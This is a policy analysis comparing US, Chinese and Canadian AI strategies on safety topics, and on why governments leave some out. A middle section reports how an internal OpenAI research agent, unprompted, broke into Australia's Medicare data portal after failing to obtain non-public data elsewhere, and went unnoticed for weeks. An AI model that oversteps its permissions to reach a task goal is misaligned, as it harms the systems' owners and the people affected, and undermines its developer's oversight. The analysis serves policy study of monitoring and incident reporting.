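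Coverage of malicious use has grown the most, since none of the first plans dealt with it properly. China's entry is weaker than it looks, though, because none of it comes from AI Plus, the country's current AI strategy.

The three countries differ most on resistance to attack, which is prominent in the American plan and almost absent from the Canadian one.

Value alignment is the only topic that a country has dropped. Canada now names it, but only when describing the mission of a private nonprofit. None of the three governments assigns work on value alignment, though the American research on control and steerability comes closest.

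China's column barely changes, partly because the scale gives no credit for its standards committee's voluntary guidance.

### Shared gaps and national ones

All three countries leave out work on alignment. Their main strategies also leave out loss of control, although China's voluntary guidance covers it. None of the strategies requires developers to tell the government when an AI system has done something harmful. The table doesn't show this gap because it applies to all four topics.

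Other gaps appear in only one country's plan. Canada's strategy omits poisoned training data and biological and chemical weapons, China's AI Plus has no lead agency for safety, and the American plan drops misinformation.

These national gaps should be easier to close because another government has already written the missing provision. Canadian officials could adapt the American text on data poisoning, for example. For the shared gaps, they would have to look beyond the three plans, to models such as Britain's fund for alignment research, or write new provisions themselves.

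### A breach that nobody ordered

The current plans can be tested against an event in June 2026, when an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), this was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

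The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. None of these accounts suggests that anyone told the agent to break in.

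The news travelled slowly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
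| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

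### Which topic does it fall under?

Malicious use doesn't cover this case, although the result looked like a cyberattack, because that category requires a person using the AI system to do harm. Resistance to attack doesn't cover it either, because the AI system carried out the intrusion and its target was an ordinary website.

Reliability is harder to rule out. A dependable research agent should stop when it has no permission to go further, and this one carried on. But it had all the skill it needed, and it got data that its task called for.

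Value alignment fits best because the agent pursued its task by means that neither its developer nor the Australian government wanted, much as the cost-cutting benefits system met its target by refusing valid claims. The agent moved on to the portal only after failing elsewhere, which looks more like persistence than a random error. But the published facts don't establish why it behaved this way. If it had mistaken the portal for part of an exercise, reliability would also be a fair label.

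Nothing suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop the agent, so the breach was not a full loss of control. But the company could not stop misbehavior it didn't know about, and it seems to have found out what the agent had done only when it reviewed old records.

So the event belongs mainly to the topic that the three countries cover worst. This classification matters in practice because the American cybersecurity order of June 2026 gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is little help when no person intended a break-in. According to Information Age, a review for the Australian government suggested a different kind of offence, under which a company could be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically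 broken the law, he did not answer directly.

### If the portal had been American, Chinese or Canadian

Suppose the same thing had happened to a government portal in each of the three countries. These are the provisions that come closest to applying:

| Stage | United States | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing | Research on control; voluntary tests of hacking ability | Voluntary advice to keep people in control at critical stages | Cooperation with frontier companies against threats from advanced AI |
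| Reporting | Voluntary sharing of threats and weaknesses | Monitoring and risk warnings, with no body in charge | Incident reporting mentioned, with no action attached |
| Investigating | AI expertise for response teams; security chiefs to consult AI officials | Emergency response, with no body in charge | Safety institute to track new risks |

The American tests would have missed part of the problem, because they measure whether a model can hack but not whether it would do so unasked, as this agent did. The early access in the cybersecurity order, which Donald Trump signed 17 days before the breach, covers models that a developer is about to share with partners, but OpenAI's agent was running inside the company. Research on control is more relevant, but DARPA had announced its programme only weeks earlier.

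The Chinese advice might have worked if a developer had followed it, because a person asked to approve the agent's next step could have refused. The Canadian provision has the most suitable wording because it covers threats "from advanced AI systems", which could include an agent that nobody directed. But the strategy does not assign the job to a particular body or require the companies to do anything.

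Ordinary cybersecurity might have helped more than any of these measures, because a portal without the weakness would have been safe from this agent whatever its goals were. The American order and the Canadian strategy both promise better protection for government systems.

The clearest failure in all three plans is on reporting, because none would have obliged OpenAI to tell anyone about the breach. In AGORA's copy of the Action Plan, one provision covers federal agencies sharing known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector. After the breach, the information had to go the other way, from a company to a government. Another provision asks agencies to "encourage" the responsible sharing of such information, but a company could ignore that encouragement.

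The introduction to the Canadian strategy's actions on safe AI lists "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents" among the things that help people make informed choices. None of the six actions that follow addresses this, so the strategy does not specify who should report what, or to whom.

The plans are also weak on incidents that cross borders, as this one did. China's 2025 diplomatic plan comes closest by proposing that countries share information about threats. Canada's strategy mentions work with Australia's AI Safety Institute, but that work concerns expertise in evaluating models. The institute waited nine days for news of a breach of an Australian government portal.

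Of the three countries, the United States does best on investigating incidents. Under the Action Plan, the federal cybersecurity agency is to revise its incident response instructions so that an agency's chief information security officer has to consult its chief AI officer and CAISI, among others. The provision is meant for AI systems that fail inside critical services, but the same consultation would help when an AI agent run by someone else causes the incident. A similar rule in Australia might have brought in the AI Safety Institute much sooner.

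Even so, this would have shortened only the smallest of the three main delays. Up to 54 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, then about 29 more before the email, then nine before the centre of government knew. A duty to report quickly could have cut the 29 days, but not the 54 if OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Developers would have to monitor their own agents more closely to shorten that delay, and none of the three plans requires them to.

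### Should a strategy deal with incidents at all?

The breach may be an unfair test of a national strategy, because a strategy sets a direction for several years while laws, police forces and response teams deal with incidents. The White House published the Action Plan 11 months before the breach and Canada launched its strategy 15 days before, so neither could have taken it into account. An agency should not have to consult a document about economic growth to find out whom to call in an emergency.

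Australia's response gives this objection some support, because it chose remedies that belong in law. In November the government said it would create a regulator and require companies to report AI breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The legislation is due in 2027.

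The objection is weak because it assumes that officials following existing procedures will recognise an AI incident when one happens. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, conducted after the breach, finds that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the breach was new in any important way, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. Technical staff confirmed and fixed a weakness in a website, as their job required, but it was less clear who was responsible for asking why an AI agent had been there.

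Strategies normally divide up such work. PM&C also expects AI to change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of emergency, not just cyber incidents, and wants the agencies that lead on each to reassess their plans. No single response team can organise that for a whole government. The problem is also unlikely to be a one-off, since OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

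A strategy can fairly be expected to name the body that receives reports of harmful behaviour by AI systems, and to commit the government to deciding whether developers must make such reports. Meeting these expectations would take little text. The American provision on incident response names the responsible agencies in only a few sentences, although it places no duty on developers. A strategy need not contain the deadlines and technical procedures for handling a breach, and it can't fairly be expected to prevent a particular one.

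Such a commitment would not cover the Medicare breach if it were limited to malicious use. PM&C recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting with time limits for AI safety problems, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Under that wording, a company would not have to establish anyone's intent, or why the agent had misbehaved, before reporting the event.

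Naming a body would not be enough. Australia already had an AI safety institute and a cyber security coordinator, and both learned of the breach late because the agency that received the email did not tell them sooner. The body also needs people who can do the work. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked of the government's proposals, "Where are those people in the plan?" National strategies are well suited to covering staffing because most already devote whole chapters to training and hiring.

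## Why governments leave safety topics out

Governments seldom say why a topic is missing from an AI strategy, so outsiders have to infer the reason from who wrote the document, when, and what else that government was doing. There is little research on the question. Faveri and Bhasin show which topics spread through 74 strategies and when, but they call the causes "underexplored". *Looking through a policy window*, which applies a standard theory of agenda-setting to AI, reports that little is known about how AI topics reach a government's agenda.

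A useful explanation has to account for uneven coverage. The American government's 2025 Action Plan, for example, has many provisions on resistance to attack and none on value alignment. Wanting growth might lead a government to neglect safety in general, but this difference in coverage is harder to explain.

### What the document was for

Perhaps drafters write about what their office handles and what the document is supposed to achieve. If so, a research plan should cover unsolved technical problems, and a plan for spreading AI should cover trust and training. Most of the cases fit. The American science council described alignment research in 2016 because its task was to list research. China's State Council, which wrote AI Plus to get people using AI, put safety last, while a standards committee, which looks for faults, warned about AI that copies itself. *Building a U.S. National Strategy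 for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes the Action Plan as an outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages. Such a document has little room for long-term problems.

Canada's 2026 strategy also fits this pattern. The department responsible for innovation and economic development issued the Government of Canada press release on it. The strategy is meant to add nearly C$200 billion to the economy, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). It mentions aligned AI only once, in a chapter on growing companies.

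*What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2021) treats national plans as signals to investors, citizens and other governments. These audiences know less about a government's intentions than the government does, and it can highlight whatever it considers favourable. A minister who hopes to attract foreign data centres therefore has little reason to write that nobody knows how to make AI systems pursue the right goals.

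A strategy's purpose doesn't always explain which safety topics it covers. Canada's 2017 strategy was a research programme but mentioned none of the four topics, and Britain's 2021 plan for the economy mentioned misaligned AI. The explanation is also circular if we infer the purpose from the document's contents. The department in charge is better evidence of purpose because it is known before anyone reads the text.

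### Safety under another heading

Some topics missing from a national AI strategy are covered in other government documents. Faveri and Bhasin suggest this is true of national security and point to Canada's *Defence Industrial Strategy* of February 2026, which discusses AI throughout. In China, the State Council's plans barely touch on loss of control, but the standards committee's frameworks cover it. Canada's 2026 AI strategy hardly mentions protecting AI systems from attack, but the country's 2023 voluntary code asks developers to do this.

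A topic missing from a national strategy is not always covered elsewhere. Kenya's strategy leaves out value alignment, and when the government published it, the country had no safety institute to take up the subject. When another document does cover the topic, that doesn't explain why the topic ended up in the weaker of the two. In China, for example, a standards committee document is weaker than a State Council one because the committee can only advise, while the State Council can instruct every ministry.

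A new government may also drop terms such as "safety" while keeping much of the same work. This describes Britain's AI Security Institute fairly well, since it launched a fund for alignment research after "safety" was removed from its name. In the United States, the June 2026 memorandum on national security requires "steerable" systems, which is close to value alignment under another name.

But some of the changes went beyond vocabulary. Britain's institute stopped focusing on bias, and the Action Plan required the standards agency to remove misinformation from its risk framework. A comparison therefore has to track the tasks themselves, whatever they are called.

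### The race with China

Governments that see AI as a race may avoid anything that could slow their own companies. In the National University of Singapore's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, the policy researcher Araz Taeihagh argues that competition between the United States and China makes both governments less willing to regulate their technology firms.

In December 2023, Denford and colleagues described why governments might be tempted to leave safety out. They wrote that Western countries were building "guardrails" while China put very little effort into limiting harm, which could help China extend its lead. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* criticises the July 2025 Action Plan for treating AI as a race to be won rather than a technology to be governed.

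The Action Plan has a good deal on stolen technology, poisoned training data, backdoors in foreign models and AI that helps people make weapons, so rivalry does not simply crowd out safety. Rivalry seems to lead governments to cover the topics in which the danger comes from an adversary and leave out the others. Value alignment does not involve an adversary, because the system that goes wrong is the country's own.

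Rivalry explains the omissions of the two largest powers better than those of other countries. Canada is not competing for military dominance, yet it mentioned alignment only once. Even in a competing country, some official bodies still raise safety concerns, as China's standards committee did when it published its warnings about loss of control.

### Is safety a luxury?

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan consider whether African governments treat safety as a luxury good, something to address once basic needs are met. They quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" when people there lack electricity.

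If this explanation is right, countries with more wealth and technical capacity should cover more safety topics. Funding follows this pattern. Britain and Canada have promised money for work on safety, while the Kenyan and Nigerian strategies set none aside. But the pattern doesn't hold for which topics a strategy names, because naming a topic requires no money. Nigeria's draft strategy lists two kinds of alignment risk, while the American Action Plan lists none.

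Fatima and colleagues, whose early Brookings work compared 34 national plans, tested a broader version of the question by asking which kinds of country write about which subjects. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* summarises the results, and their 2021 study gives the method. They began with 53 measures of each country's politics and economy and kept 17, which fell into five groups: democracy, effective government, willingness to reform, political participation, and technical environment (conditions for technology firms and public support for research). They compared these with each plan's scores on public services, research, data, algorithmic ethics and governance. None of these five subjects is one of the four safety topics, though ethics and governance come closest.

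None of the 25 reported simple correlations between a country's characteristics and its plan is statistically significant. With 34 countries, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.34 in either direction to pass the usual test. The strongest, between effective government and coverage of governance, is −0.31.

The researchers then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions, instead of single causes, that usually go with a given outcome. Each country gets a score from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs to a group such as "democracies". On a democracy index that runs to 10, for example, a country with 8 or more is fully in the group and one with 5 is halfway. A computer then searches the scores for these combinations. Consistency measures how reliably countries that fit the combinations have the outcome, and coverage measures how much of the outcome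 the combinations account for.

| Subject of the plan | Main recipe for high coverage in the plan | Consistency of all recipes | Coverage of all recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic ethics | Democracy with a weak technical environment | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Governance | Democracy with willingness to reform | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Research | None found, since nearly every plan is strong on it | – | – |

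The countries that fit the ethics recipe include New Zealand, India, Lithuania, Spain, Mexico and Uruguay. Technically stronger democracies such as Britain, Canada and Denmark did not reach the high outcome, which is the reverse of what the luxury explanation predicts. The researchers suggest that countries with weaker technology sectors want to protect themselves from AI built elsewhere, or find it easier to write rules before they have an industry. They present the idea that such countries are "playing catch up" as speculation.

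The finding deserves caution. Five conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, almost as many as there are countries, so a recipe can be based on only a few countries. The ethics recipes also leave more than half of the outcome unexplained. Results for individual countries are unstable too. The 2021 study puts Russia among the countries with low coverage of ethics, but a later study by three of the same four researchers (Denford and colleagues) puts it in the highest group.

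Their attempt to judge whether governments meant what they wrote is even harder to use, because the Brookings article and the study define inadvertent disclosure in almost opposite ways. In the article, it means that a government's plan leaves out a concern that the country's circumstances reveal. In the study, it means that the plan includes a concern that the country's circumstances don't support.

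### Victims and familiar laws

Iluobe and Selvan also offer a more practical explanation. Disinformation, bias and privacy breaches have identifiable victims, fit within laws officials already know, and create political pressure. Deepfakes may target the politicians who approve the strategy. Harms from misaligned systems are more diffuse and harder to turn into a specific measure, so a government that recognises them may still not know what to write in its strategy.

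This accurately predicts the order in which topics appear. The Canadian strategy's chapter on protection and China's five-year plan both include deepfakes and privacy, but neither includes misaligned systems. Public mood may matter as well as actual victims. Denford and colleagues found that plans tended to cover algorithmic ethics less in countries where regulation and public opinion were friendlier to AI. They inferred that governments facing public discontent have to put more effort into the subject.

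Existing law can address a harm caused by an AI system without anyone asking what the system was trained to achieve. Fatima and colleagues mention an automated system with which the Dutch government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The victims were numerous and identifiable, but a family in that position complains of an unjust accusation, which the law has long recognized as a harm. If the hypothetical benefits office's cost-cutting system caused a scandal, the next strategy would probably promise fairness and a right of appeal. These would help the claimants but wouldn't require a contractor to disclose the system's objective.

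The explanation doesn't easily account for topics that governments cover before anyone has been hurt. The American plan is strictest on synthetic DNA, in order to prevent a biological attack that has not happened. But officials have dealt with dangerous pathogens for decades, so having a familiar remedy may affect what governments cover more than having visible victims does.

### What companies want

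Industry influence is the most studied explanation. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) starts from the political scientist John Kingdon's idea that policy changes when three "streams" meet: a problem that people recognise, a workable solution and a favourable political mood. Large technology companies act in all three. According to the paper, they fund research and sponsor journalism, which affects what people see as a problem, and they make technical products that governments adopt as solutions. They also pay for lobbying and hire former officials. The same researchers' 2026 paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, adds that the effects depend on a country's institutions and politics.

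*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorted the methods of influence into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common arguments in support were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires something else. The Action Plan's opening attack on "red tape" would fit this list, though a president can oppose regulation without being lobbied.

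These figures cannot show how far companies changed any policy, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure this. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, journalists wrote the articles they studied around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international summits, not the drafting of national strategies.

If companies shaped the strategies, we would expect the strategies to leave out measures that would cost companies money. This could explain why the American, Chinese and Canadian plans don't require anyone to report harmful behaviour by AI systems. It explains the lack of work on value alignment much less well, because public alignment research costs developers nothing and may improve their products, and OpenAI helped pay for Britain's alignment fund. If companies decide which problems officials think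 about, those that talk most about controlling their own models should have got the subject into more strategies.

Companies that lobby on AI also have differing interests. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) reports that lobbying activity on AI in the United States grew by 265 per cent in three years, but software and services companies accounted for only 30 per cent of the lobbyists in 2025. Others worked for health care, finance, media and manufacturing, where many firms buy AI systems and have good reason to want reliable ones. The blogger cainhillier writes in *Capitol Hill Climbing* that AI firms fund both sides of the debate on regulation.

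Comparing drafts of a strategy with what companies asked for would provide better evidence. That is difficult in Canada, where oversight of lobbying is outdated and ineffective, according to Black, Wu and colleagues (2026), who studied four attempts by large technology companies to shape policy. Iluobe and Selvan believe companies also help push safety aside in Africa, but give no example of a company changing a strategy there.

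### Copying the early strategies

Policy diffusion means that one government's choices influence another's. Faveri and Bhasin see it in national strategies growing more alike, especially after 2020, and think that Canada, China and Finland set the language that later strategies adopted. They write that officials may study the experience of early movers, a practice called lesson-drawing, or may fear losing business to countries with more attractive rules. The EU can also press its members through formal coordination and its AI Act. African Union members face little such pressure, but Faveri and Bhasin suspect that many have too few specialists to write a strategy from scratch, so they draw on the African Union's.

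If AI strategies spread by diffusion, a safety topic missing from the first ones should also be missing from most later ones, especially in countries with few people to draft them. Canada's and China's 2017 strategies both left out value alignment, and most later governments have done little with it. The African Union's strategy and most of its members' strategies pay little attention to long-term risks.

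Governments can produce similar documents without copying each other. Faveri and Bhasin warn that governments may respond independently to the same event, and every government saw ChatGPT at the same time. Nigeria released its draft in the same month as the African Union's strategy, so it can hardly have used the finished text as a template. Denford and colleagues had earlier found relatively few similarities between the plans of culturally similar countries, and their 2023 ratings put the United States high on all six attributes and Canada low on all six, which suggests that neighbours and allies had not copied each other much.

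Copying can also spread a safety measure, as when several countries set up safety institutes with British help. Copying therefore explains how a gap survives from one strategy to the next, but not why the first drafters left it. The passages that Faveri and Bhasin saved from each strategy would allow a closer test, because shared wording is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared topic.

### What officials knew

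Some early strategies left topics out only because they were written before the risks were apparent. In 2017, nobody had seen a chatbot write a convincing phishing email in seconds, and coverage of malicious use has since grown more than coverage of any other topic. If ignorance were the main reason for the gaps, they should close as knowledge spreads.

Value alignment does not follow that pattern, because the American research plan of 2016 was already public when Canada and China wrote their first strategies. But drafting teams don't necessarily know what specialists know. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) argues that governments have been losing their own technical experts for decades, which would make it easy for drafting teams to miss a published idea.

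Ignorance is least convincing where the same government had already written about the subject, as Canada had about attacks on AI systems.

### Three countries before and after

Comparing a country with itself is the strongest test available, because its political system and legal tradition stay much the same while its strategy changes. It is still far from an experiment, since several other things changed too:

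| | Canada, 2017 to 2026 | United States, 2023 to 2025 | Britain, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Research programme → strategy for the whole economy | Research plan and executive order → plan for industry, defence and diplomacy | Strategy for the whole economy → plan for growth |
| Party in power | Same | Changed | Changed |
| ChatGPT's release | Between the two | Before both | Between the two |
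| Value alignment | Not named → named once | Named → not named | Assigned → left to the safety institute |

Canada went from covering none of the four topics to at least naming all four. This supports the explanations based on a strategy's purpose and a government's knowledge, because a strategy for the whole economy has more reason to mention fraud than a programme for hiring professors does, and deepfakes were widely known by 2026. The two explanations are hard to separate, but the earlier programme's second phase gives some evidence that a broader purpose was not enough. The government widened the programme to include commercialisation and standards in 2021, before ChatGPT, and still named none of the topics.

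The purpose of Canada's strategy affected which topics got the most space. The two themes in the title of Aldane (2026), *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, match the strategy's emphasis on deepfakes, privacy and foreign suppliers. The strategy is also evidence against the idea that governments simply repeat their earlier plans.

Federal officials in the United States had known about the value alignment problem since 2016, so ignorance cannot explain why the topic disappeared. A lack of money cannot explain it either. A change of party is not enough to explain it, since Donald Trump's first administration kept the strategy on safety and security in its 2019 research plan.

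The explanation that best fits the change in American coverage of alignment is the purpose of each document. All the American plans that dealt with alignment were research plans, and the 2025 document was not. But the president, the official attitude to regulation and the emphasis on beating China changed at about the same time as the type of document, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The growth in lobbying doesn't settle the matter, because it began under Biden.

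The overdue national research plan would be a better test because it should be the same kind of document as the 2023 plan. If it includes value alignment again, the Action Plan probably left the topic out because of that document's purpose. If the topic is still missing, rivalry, industry influence and the new government's priorities all become more likely explanations.

Britain's 2021 strategy and 2025 plan differ less in kind than the other countries' documents do. The strategy named misaligned AI, while the plan left most of the detail on safety to the institute, which then started its alignment fund. Someone who compared only these two documents would conclude that Britain had lost interest in safety just as it began to fund alignment work. This is the best evidence that governments handle safety outside their national strategies, and that a change of name can mislead.

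The change of party did not cause the increase, because the Conservatives set up the institute in 2023. The view that industry influence keeps alignment off the agenda is also hard to reconcile with the fact that a technology investor wrote the 2025 plan and AI companies helped pay for the fund.

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, in which people described AI as a threat to humanity. The British case doesn't show whether better models or alarm about them mattered more. The models made the alarm possible, but other governments saw the same models and reacted less strongly. If the alarm mattered more, attention to safety could fade once the public gets used to the technology.

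### Leaving a topic out on purpose

An omission can also be a sensible decision. Faveri and Bhasin point out that a policy is not necessarily worse for lacking some element, since the right contents depend on the problem and on the government dealing with it. Denford and colleagues compare the American plan to a restaurant that has the most complete menu but whose dishes are not all equally good, and warn that trying to do everything can distract from what matters most. The case for leaving topics out is even stronger in a poor country, where a health ministry that cannot supply its clinics with reliable electricity should not be paying for research on superintelligence.

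Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument but reply that many of the risks are not distant, because disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm and dependence on foreign technology is growing. They also argue that safety and development compete less than governments assume, since the supposed trade-off depends partly on politics and on who sets the agenda. They warn that once a country has bought its systems, built its infrastructure and accepted other people's standards, it will find them hard to change.

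The point about present harm is sound, but it mostly supports work on malicious use and reliability, which African strategies already cover to some extent. Lock-in is the better argument for value alignment. Requiring a contractor to disclose a benefits system's objective costs a ministry almost nothing before it signs the contract. Five years later, when the old caseworkers have left and the records are in the contractor's format, the same demand could be very expensive. By this argument, a poor country needs to set a few conditions before it buys a system, but it doesn't need to fund alignment research.

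The argument for leaving a topic out also assumes that somebody considered it and decided against including it, but readers can't tell whether that happened if the strategy never mentions the topic. A government could show that it made this decision in one sentence, by naming the topic and saying who deals with it instead. Britain did this for attacks on AI systems in 2021, when it referred readers to a forthcoming cyber strategy.
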